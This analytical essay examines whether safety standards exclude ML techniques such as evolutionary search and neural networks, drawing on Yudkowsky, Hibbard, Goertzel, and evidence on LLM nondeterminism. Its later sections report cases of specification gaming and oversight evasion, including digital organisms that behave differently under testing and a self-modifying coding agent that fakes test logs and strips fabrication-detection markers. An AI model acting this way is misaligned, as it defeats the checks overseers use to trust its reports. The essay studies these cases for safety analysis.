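# Whether safety requirements restrict which machine-learning architectures are permissible

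## What does it mean for a safety requirement to rule out an architecture?

Safety-critical systems are machines and programs that can injure or kill people if they fail, such as railway signals, aircraft flight controls or the emergency stop on an industrial saw. Before such a system goes into service, its makers usually have to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. The accepted methods for doing this developed around software that engineers write by hand from a list of requirements. In machine learning, people instead supply examples or a scoring rule, and a computer searches for a program that does well on them.

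Some engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers conclude that whole families of techniques should not be used in safety-critical work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, took a similar view of evolutionary programming in the design of very capable AI. Others reply that rules should cover only how a system performs, regardless of how people built it. Here, "architecture" means the kind of system that computes an answer, such as a decision tree, a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. It also covers the way people produce the system, since many of the objections are to the production method.

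### The argument and its premises

Most arguments for exclusion have the same shape:

1. Safety requires property P.
2. Systems made by method M lack P, or nobody can show that they have it.
3. So M is impermissible.

A recent example is *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), which promotes its author's own framework for documents governing AI. Zietsman argues that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, breaks down for AI because it assumes that the same input always gives the same output, and a neural network trained on data does not satisfy that assumption. But part of the support for this is that no requirements document specifies the network's parameters, and a network whose parameters can't be linked to requirements can still give the same output every time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that a trained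 model which has stopped learning is in fact deterministic. Zietsman does have a case for systems that pick their outputs partly at random, as many language models do.

So the second premise can be factually false. The first can fail too, and traceability, the linking of code to requirements, is a good test of it. A line of code doesn't hurt anyone merely because it serves no requirement, but DO-178C counts such code as a certification finding even when it works correctly, as Zietsman explains. This is sensible, because unexplained code may do things that nobody thought to check. But traceability then matters as part of one particular way of showing safety, and a developer with another convincing way might do without it.

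Saying that a system lacks P is also different from saying that it cannot be shown to have P. The second claim depends on the methods available for examining the system, which improve. For example, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes safety nets, in which a lookup table corrects a neural network's errors. The combination is provably correct on every input in a finite, fully known set. A regulator has good reason to refuse a system in either case, because it has to decide on the evidence it has, but the difference affects how long the refusal should last.

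Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to jobs for which P is necessary. For example, a network that plans a saw's cuts to save timber may need none of the properties that the saw's blade guard needs, provided the guard works independently of the network.

### The method, the product and change during use

Objections to a technique can concern how people produce a system, what the finished system is like, or whether it keeps changing after delivery. One of these objections applies without the others more often than one would expect from the debate.

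A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes on the results. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process, often millions of times.

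An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate programs or designs, which may be random. The computer ranks them with a scoring rule, discards the poor scorers, and copies the good ones with random alterations, sometimes splicing two together. It then scores the new generation and repeats the process, which doesn't require an explanation of why an alteration helped.

Both methods involve chance, but either can produce a fixed product that contains no randomness. How a product was made also doesn't determine how hard it is to check. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a word-for-word adoption of a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers cases in which a learning algorithm sets a model's parameters and engineers then analyse and verify them. The ordinary safety process can apply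 to such a model, much as if the engineers had chosen the parameters themselves. Problems arise when the parameters are too complex for anyone to understand, which the report describes as common with neural networks.

Whether a system changes during use is a separate matter. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Assessors can examine a fixed system before it flies, but they cannot examine every version of an adapting one, so they would have to assess the learning process.

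Regulators sometimes use one term for two separate properties. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US medical-device regulator, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. A language model with frozen weights that samples its answers does not change with use, but it can give different results for the same input. A program that updates itself by a fixed rule may change daily and still be deterministic, in the sense that the same input in the same internal state always gives the same output.

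### Five properties that people run together

Five words do most of the work in these arguments:

- Determinism: the same input in the same state always gives the same output.
- Predictability: people can tell in advance, well enough for the purpose, what the system will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
- Verifiability: somebody can establish that the system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what it must and must not do. The strictest form is formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range.
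- Traceability: people can link each part of a program to the requirement it serves, and each requirement to a test.
- Explainability: people can find out, in terms they understand, which factors led to an output. A model whose working they cannot follow that far is opaque. Publishing all of a network's weights does not cure this.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. An imaginary machine, for example, has eight guard switches, each open or closed, and a specification that lists whether the motor may run for each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations. An engineer trains a small neural network to make that decision and then freezes it. The network is deterministic. It is also verifiable, because a laptop can quickly check its output for all 256 combinations against the specification. After that check it is predictable too, because no untried input remains. But no single weight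 serves any particular requirement, so the requirements can be traced only to the network as a whole, and reading the weights may not reveal why combination 173 stops the motor.

If the switches are replaced with a camera that takes black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The network is still deterministic, but nobody can test every input, so some other argument is needed to establish that its behaviour is predictable. There is also no longer a specification, because no one can write down which pictures show a hand near the blade. In machine learning, the choice of training data takes the specification's place, according to the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. An assessor therefore has no individual statements to trace the network's behaviour back to or check it against.

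A hand-written program can have the opposite profile. Suppose it cuts the motor whenever a switch opens and, once all eight have closed, waits a random time of up to one second before restarting. This program is not deterministic, but an engineer can still verify that the motor never runs with a guard open, point to the line responsible, explain every stop and predict each restart to within a second. The lack of determinism matters very little for this job. Determinism helps an assessor mainly by making tests repeatable, and a repeatable result can still be wrong. Pai observes that a frozen model which gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time.

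### Safety integrity levels

Industrial standards set numerical targets for safety. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic equipment that performs safety functions, does this with four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do. In this case, when somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment determines how reliably the function must work, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. The required level in this example is SIL 2.

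The measure depends on how often the function has to act. For one that rarely has to act, engineers use the probability that it fails when called on. For one that acts often or continuously they use a failure rate per hour, as HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, explains. IEC (2003) gives these bands in IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries:

| Level | Probability of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
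|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If workers lift the blade's cover many times a day, the hourly band applies. SIL 2 then means one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours of non-stop running, or roughly 114 to 1,140 years, and SIL 4 is a hundred times stricter.

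Such figures suit hardware, which wears out at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers call this systematic failure. A note in the IEC standard for process plants states that many systematic causes can only be assessed qualitatively. IEC 61508 therefore also specifies techniques and measures for reaching each level, as the IEC guide explains, and these can affect the choice of architecture. A target failure rate alone is neutral between a neural network and hand-written rules, but a list of development techniques drawn up with hand-written software in mind favours the rules.

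Aviation goes further and gives software no failure probability at all, only a required degree of rigour in development. Pai expects regulators to want numbers for learned components, and shows how a deterministic model can have one:

Pr(failure) = Σₓ w(x) · Pr(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the model answers input x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. Pai's example is a network that looks for "No Entry" signs at airports. If it misses every snow-covered sign and no others, and one sign in a thousand has snow on it, its failure probability is 0.001 per sign, even though the network is deterministic. At a snowier airport, the same software would have a higher failure probability. Any failure rate for a learned model therefore holds only for a stated mix of inputs.

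### Four ways a rule can exclude a technique

The most direct way for a safety requirement to rule out an architecture is to forbid it by name. Some international standards explicitly forbid AI, according to the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. Such a ban applies whatever a maker can prove about a particular product, and it lasts until someone amends the standard.

A rule can also require a property that the technique lacks, without mentioning AI. Aviation's traceability requirement is an example. The FAA says that a designer normally derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can justify the link. With a learned model, the lowest-level requirements are the model itself, perhaps thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no one can trace those weights back to the higher-level requirements. More testing will not restore the link, so either the technique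 has to change or the regulator has to accept a substitute for traceability. The FAA expects to need new assurance methods.

A safety requirement can also rule out an architecture in a subtler way, by demanding evidence that nobody can yet produce. Such a rule may look entirely neutral. The 2003 IEC standard for process plants permits a SIL 4 function only if its makers explicitly demonstrate, by analysis and testing, that it meets its target, or if they have extensive operating experience with the components and enough data on hardware failures. A new technique has no operating experience, so if no method of analysis works on it either, it meets neither condition, even though the standard never mentions it. This kind of exclusion can end without a change to the rule, once researchers develop a method of analysis that works.

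Finally, a rule can permit a technique but make compliance too burdensome. The FDA noted in 2019 that many changes to learning software, including retraining on new data, would need a new review under its existing guidance. That would be workable for a product retrained once a year but not for one that learns every day, so the agency was proposing a different scheme. The FAA likewise requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, and accepts that this limits how often makers can update. It also warns against undue burdens on lower-risk uses, because regulators need experience from those uses to work out how to assess higher-risk ones. Rules that make a technique impractical for small drones may therefore also delay the evidence needed to decide whether to allow it in airliners.

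## Why was evolutionary programming called unsuited to safe AI, and was that right?

Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known objection to evolutionary programming in AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he called the technique "intrinsically unsuited" to Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose makers have given it motives that are good for people. He was thinking of a machine that redesigns itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than any human, not of certification.

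Yudkowsky also criticized neural networks. He wrote that they are opaque and hard to make transparent, because the people who perfected them weren't thinking about safety. He objected that evolutionary programming is stochastic, meaning that it relies on chance, and does not precisely preserve its target in the code it produces. The code does its job most of the time under the tested conditions, but it may also do something else.

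In the three-step form of the previous section, the argument runs as follows:

1. A self-improving AI is safe only if it keeps exactly the same goal through many rewrites.
2. Evolutionary programming does not keep the goal exactly.
3. So nobody should build such an AI that way.

This argument doesn't cover using evolution to design a saw guard, which never rewrites itself. Chance also matters less to the argument than the word "stochastic" suggests. A programmer can make an evolutionary search deterministic by recording the random numbers it uses and rerunning it with identical results, but the code it produces will have the same hidden side effects, because the search still keeps whatever passes the test.

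Yudkowsky feared that researchers would develop techniques powerful enough to build a dangerous AI but useless for building a safe one, and would then have to redo thirty years of work. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which firms paid heavily to fix software that stored years as two digits.

### How a machine could keep its goal

An AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting its own code would judge a rewrite by the goals it has now, and would usually reject one that changed them. Some people conclude instead that no goal would last in an AI that can change its own code. Yudkowsky replied that being able to do something is different from wanting to do it. He wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people don't die. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a chapter he later wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses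 Gandhi as the example.

That leaves honest mistakes, where the AI tries to keep its goal but writes code that doesn't preserve it. Yudkowsky looked to chip design for a way to avoid these. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so they prove the design correct. A person picks the next intermediate result, a theorem-proving program fills in the formal steps, and a simple checker verifies each one, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine the person's inventiveness with the checker's rigour when it modified itself. He offered this as one possible way to keep goals stable and did not develop it, but he pointed to a related idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

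Evolutionary search has no such step. An alteration that damages the goal will disappear only if the damage lowers the score.

### The 2001 argument and how it hardened

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained why damage to an AI's goals might raise its score. In his example, somebody copies an AI many times, mutates the copies at random and keeps the best chess players. Suppose the original AI plays chess only because winning serves some larger purpose, and that purpose never changes its moves during the tournament. A mutant that has lost the purpose and simply tries to win has an advantage, because it plays just as well and wastes less effort. After enough generations, only the drive to win is left. Yudkowsky argued that, in general, blind evolution eventually removes any sensitivity to context that doesn't affect the score.

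He also rejected the popular idea that an evolved AI would automatically want to survive and reproduce. The tournament threatens the AI's pawns but never its memory, so the AI would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns but not itself.

In 2001, though, he did not rule evolution out. He could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe, but he thought directed evolution "might be made to work", at greater risk than letting an AI improve itself deliberately. As safeguards, he suggested that designers could exempt the goal system from mutation, test each component separately so that a damaged one fails its own test, and include scenarios that test for friendliness. They could also keep copies of the original AI to spot later drift.

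Yudkowsky's most interesting safeguard was a pair of screens for harmful mutations. The first would use a tenth of the available computing capacity and the second all of it. If anything harmful got past the first screen, the designers should abandon the project, even if the second screen caught it. The reasoning is that very few harmful mutations are hard to spot, so many should slip past the weak screen before one slips past both. If the strong screen finds nothing that the weak one missed, that is evidence that nothing has slipped past both. Yudkowsky thought that a project with all these precautions "would probably work out okay", although he saw no reason to attempt it.

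Yudkowsky sounded less accommodating by the time of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which calls wiping out humanity an easier problem than building Friendly AI and gives directed evolution as an example of a self-modifying system that would be enough for the easier problem. His reason, which he repeated in 2008, was that such a system keeps no fixed target.

This probably reflects a change of mind that Yudkowsky describes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In late 2002 he decided that AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been lethal, and that his careful arguments for accepting the risk would have protected nobody. He concluded that the only safe policy for someone that ignorant would have been not to proceed until he knew it was safe, so "would probably work out okay" was a reason to stop. He had also lost faith in his own safeguards. In 2006 he told Bill Hibbard,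 a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in the 2001 book that he would still call correct, though some of its criticisms of other methods held up. The exchange is in Hibbard's *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message to several mailing lists.

So the harsher judgment in 2008 may be due as much to a changed view of the burden of proof as to any new knowledge about evolutionary methods.

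### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

Repetition is what makes small errors matter. Yudkowsky gives no figures, but suppose that each rewrite has a 0.999 chance of keeping the goal intact, that the chances are independent, and that a lost goal never comes back. After 1,000 rewrites the chance that the goal has survived is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. After 5,000 rewrites it is below 1%. To have a 99% chance of keeping the goal through 1,000 rewrites, the AI could afford a failure in only about one rewrite in 100,000. That is the strict end of SIL 4 for a function that acts on demand.

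The result depends heavily on the assumptions that rewrites fail independently and at a constant rate. If the rewriting method instead has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that ruins the goal straight away, and otherwise never fails, the first rewrite carries the same risk as before, but the chance of keeping the goal through 1,000 rewrites is 99.9%. The failure rate might also fall as the AI becomes better at programming. If it starts at 0.1% and halves with every rewrite, the total risk never exceeds about 0.2%. The failure rate could equally rise if the code grows more complicated faster than the AI's ability to check it improves.

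The calculation also leaves out error correction. Suppose a check catches 99% of the rewrites that damage the goal, and the AI goes back to its previous version each time. The failure rate drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, which restores the 99% chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites. This may be an easy fix for accidental errors, but it is much less reliable with evolutionary search. If damaged versions score higher than intact ones, as in the chess tournament, the search will keep producing them until one gets past the check and multiplies. An AI that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite the check.

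The calculation also treats a goal as either intact or lost, when a rewrite might shift it only slightly. If 1,000 shifts go in random directions, they partly cancel out and typically add up to about 32 times a single shift (the square root of 1,000), compared with 1,000 times if they all go the same way. Selection for a score tends to push in one direction, so evolution is more likely to produce the larger total shift.

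Even a large shift in an AI's goals needn't be a disaster in every respect. In their 2014 chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Perfectly preserving that code would have been a tragedy. They don't think random change is the answer, since the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice. The AI would therefore have to preserve some ability to improve its ethics, which is much harder to specify or test than a fixed list of goals.

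This arithmetic isn't specific to evolution. Errors would also compound if human programmers rewrote a system 1,000 times, and their error rates are probably worse than one in 1,000. A formal proof avoids this compounding only for the goal as written, so if the goal is stated wrongly, the AI will preserve the mistake.

### Hibbard and Goertzel's replies

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky used a 2001 proposal by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had suggested giving intelligent machines an innate love of humans by training them to recognise human happiness, for example in people's faces, and rewarding them when people are happy. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

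Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one simple kind of neural network. He also found Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent machine would immediately see the difference between a face and a drawing, but wouldn't necessarily categorize them as people want, because the images don't determine which should count as happiness.

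Yudkowsky is right about the logic. Hibbard answered that people mostly agree about such categories, and that a machine would learn to agree too if its makers rewarded agreement. That may work for familiar cases, but it leaves open what the machine would do in situations that weren't in its training.

Hibbard's more general objection applies to evolution because he counted natural selection as a form of reinforcement learning, with survival as the reward. He thought that effective learning tends to need unexpected moves such as genetic mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas", which seemed hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wish to prove that a design would never violate certain conditions. Hibbard also thought it was impossible to prove that a design would stay friendly forever, so about the best anyone could offer was one "more likely" to be friendly.

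But a system can generate ideas wildly and still be strict about which ones it adopts. Mathematicians, for example, guess freely and accept only what they can prove. The conflict Hibbard saw arises only if nobody can prove the best ideas safe. That may well be true, but he doesn't show it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with Yudkowsky's institute, gave a fuller case against provable safety in a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, while real computers obey laws of physics that scientists keep revising. He also argued that nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like "safety" into a goal precise enough for a proof to refer to. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would have some "fundamental unpredictability".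 He had sketched a design, called GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that nobody can predict a highly intelligent system's individual actions, and argue that engineers should instead verify what it is trying to do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't foresee its moves but had good reason to expect them to lead to a win. Goertzel, however, doubted that anyone could build a practical system and prove in advance that it would never stray far from its initial goal.

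If he is right, the argument against evolution is much weaker as a way of choosing between techniques, because no usable technique could satisfy it. It would still be an argument against building such a machine at all. Goertzel instead wanted researchers to build early, limited systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide what to do next. He was less worried about drift because he thought human values were "fairly robust" and had always changed over time.

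Engineering also looks more like evolution than the 2008 argument suggests. Engineers seldom derive a design from theory alone. They modify older designs, test them and fix what breaks. Unlike evolution, they can usually say why they made a change, but the difference is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky also did not name a finished alternative. He and Bostrom suggested only that AI based on probability theory and expected utility (Bayesian AI) "seems more amenable" to predictable self-modification than genetic algorithms, and they called even that controversial.

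### Can people read what evolution produces?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise a separate objection that applies to much less advanced systems. They imagine a bank whose software turns down black mortgage applicants, although it has no data on race. If the software is a complicated neural network or was produced by directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of explicit questions, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses in poor areas.

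This comparison is weaker than it looks. Evolution is a method of producing systems, and it can produce a decision tree. How readable that tree is depends largely on its size. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, makes a similar point about methods usually called transparent. A system of 200 logical rules may be easy to follow, but it's not clear that one with 100,000 rules is.

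Evolved programs do have a particular tendency to sprawl. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 1998 that they are often very long, with many irrelevant parts attached to the core that performs the task. Finding that core by hand is usually laborious and sometimes almost impossible. This happens because, as in the chess tournament, useless code persists when it doesn't lower the score. Subtracting points for length makes programs shorter but doesn't make them clear.

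### Evolved circuits, programs and antennas

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, described the classic evolved artefact in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, so he used an evolutionary search to set 100 cells of a chip whose wiring a computer can reset. The computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played both tones and scored how different the outputs were. After a few thousand generations, the search had produced a circuit that worked.

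Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Some had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. It also got worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, or took it outside the range of temperatures at which it had evolved. The circuit apparently relied on physical quirks of that particular chip. It did what Thompson had asked for under the tested conditions, but by means he had not asked for, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky later warned about. Thompson later improved the test by evolving circuits on several chips at once, under different conditions, and got designs that tolerated much more variation.

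Software offers even more opportunities to exploit flaws in a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects dozens of cases. In one, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, but the test checked only that the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and because of how the researchers had written the comparison, it and the other candidates then got perfect scores. In a third, a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier rewarded gentle braking. The evolved solutions applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero.

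One case is more worrying, because the researcher was trying to apply a safeguard. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying digital organisms and wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment. The population evolved to recognise that environment by its inputs and stop copying there, so fast mutants passed the test and went on multiplying outside it. This required no intention to deceive, because Ofria's procedure removed only the fast mutants that copied themselves quickly in the test.

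Researchers sent in these anecdotes because they found them memorable, so the anecdotes show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Many evolved designs work as intended. One example is an antenna that Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. It looks like a bent paper clip, a shape an engineer would be unlikely to draw. The search scored candidates by simulating how they would radiate, and the team then built the best ones and measured them in a test chamber. A pair of evolved antennas reached an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team adjusted the requirements and evolved a new antenna within weeks. The satellites flew with it in 2006.

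Engineers could trust the antenna without understanding its shape because they could directly measure how well it sent and received at known frequencies over a known range of angles. The physics of antennas is also well understood, so there was little room for unexpected side effects. Thompson's circuit had a simple job too, but he scored it on only one chip in one laboratory, which left out most of the conditions a user would care about.

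### Evolution with a language model

The mutations in these experiments were blind. In 2001 Yudkowsky had asked whether blind mutation was a sensible use of computing power. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computing power and testing a change takes 10. It can use 990 units to think up one change, use 90 units to think up each of ten changes, or test 100 random changes without thinking about any of them. He thought an intelligent system would nearly always do better with fewer, more considered attempts, and found it difficult to imagine a mature AI using evolution for anything bigger than a sorting routine.

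Yudkowsky was right about blind mutation but wrong about what would replace it. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an evolutionary search in which language models write the mutations. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic scoring function. The system picks promising earlier programs from a database, prompts the models for improvements, runs and scores the results, and adds the good ones to the database. It therefore combines both techniques Yudkowsky objected to in 2008, opaque networks and selection by score, although the finished product is ordinary source code.

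DeepMind saw this as a reason to use it. One of the evolved programs helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It is a short function that compares what a job needs with what each machine has free. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred it to a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they considered essential for such an important system. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for that case. Anyone can check the method by working through the algebra, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it.

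*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, describes a system much closer to Yudkowsky's scenario. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the researchers considered its requirement of proof impractical and relied on tests instead. The system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software, and it edits its own code. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and versions that still work are archived so that later ones can be derived from them. The language model itself does not change. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%.

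Zhang and colleagues noticed that some agents faked tool use. An agent might produce a log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The researchers tried to evolve this fault away, using a score that relied on special markers in the agent's records to detect fabrications. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The detector would then miss any fabrications that continued. The researchers discovered this by reading the archive, which records how every version changed.

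Something very similar had happened more than forty years earlier in Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented new rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. The rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard he added, so he finally protected a small section that the rest of the program could not modify. Yudkowsky, who tells the story in his 2001 book, thought that such protection would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not in the long term, because a maturing AI would need to improve its goal system too.

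The Darwin Gödel Machine supports his 2008 claim more directly than any older example. It modified itself over many generations and its score went up, but at least one lineage lost what the score was supposed to measure. The researchers caught the problem, helped by readable code, a complete history and a frozen model. A version that could retrain its own neural network would have been much harder to audit.

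### When checking the product is enough

If engineers can check a finished product completely, it doesn't matter how random the search that produced it was. They can check the matrix method completely and the antenna almost completely. They could also completely check an evolved controller for the previous section's machine with eight guard switches. A rule against evolutionary methods would exclude such products for no benefit.

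However, the check has to be separate from the search, and it matters when the search runs. MIRI quotes Peter Fleming and Robin Purshouse, two control engineers, who wrote in 2002 that evolutionary algorithms did not at first sight seem suited to safety-critical uses, because nothing guarantees that their results will be good enough for use on-line. That is a serious problem for an aircraft controller that has to evolve its next move in flight. It matters far less when engineers run the search beforehand and have months to test the result, because they can discard a bad one.

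An incomplete test is a bigger problem for evolved designs than for hand-made ones, because a search tries so many candidates. Suppose one possible design in a million has a dangerous flaw that earns it a top score. An engineer who tries 20 designs has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of trying a flawed one. A search that tries ten million at random is almost certain to find one, and will keep it as one of the best. More computing power makes this worse unless the test improves too. Holding back some tests from the search helps, as long as the designers don't keep rerunning the search until something passes those as well.

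When a test is incomplete, people can still read the product and look for problems, as Novikov's team could with a short scheduling function. They can't do this when the product is thousands of lines of tangled code or a large neural network, which is often when evolution is most attractive. Fleming and Pursehouse (2001), in *Genetic Algorithms in Control Systems Engineering*, recommend genetic algorithms for their robustness on problems that don't suit formal, rigorous analysis. Solutions to those problems are likely to be hard to check as well.

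No test can show that Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would be good for people in every situation, and a mind more capable than its makers is unlikely to be short enough for them to read. The AI would also design its successors, so a complete check would have to cover everything they might build. His objection to selecting programs by their scores therefore still holds for this kind of AI. It applies equally to a neural network that people train by rewarding good test results, even without evolution.

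## Is a neural network deterministic, and would that make it predictable?

Another common objection to neural networks, and one of Zietsman's, is that they don't give the same output twice. On paper, this is false of any frozen network. A small one with two layers computes

f(x) = W₂ · g(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, the Ws and bs are numbers fixed by training, and g is a simple rule such as "replace negative numbers with zero". Nothing in the formula depends on chance. Larger networks have more layers and some other operations, but they are still fixed formulas. Yet anyone who asks a chatbot the same question twice will probably get two different answers. The variation must come from the way people run the formula.

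### Where the variation comes from

Much of the randomness in a language model's output is deliberate. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the one with the highest score, and at zero it always takes the highest-scoring token. Operators can also keep the random draws but make them repeatable by reusing the seed, which is the starting value for the formula that generates the random numbers.

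However, a seed fixes only the draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, and the scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and part of the excess remains after the second addition. Language models often use 16-bit numbers, for which rounding is much coarser. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), switching to 32 bits removes most of the variation.

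Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when a graphics chip (GPU) multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit, and that the usual calculations for producing text are repeatable in the same way. It rejects, for language models, the popular theory that results vary because the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions.

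The main cause is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. When a request is alone, the GPU splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, there is enough work to occupy the processors without splitting each sum, so one processor adds all four numbers from left to right. The rounding therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, which affects everything the model writes afterwards.

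Thinking Machines Lab notes that such a server is deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but not from the point of view of a single user. This matters for safety rules because a hospital that sends questions to a shared language model may get answers that depend on other users' requests. A network on its own chip inside a saw can avoid this problem by processing one picture at a time.

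### What it costs to remove

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with responses of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

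The researchers then replaced the GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

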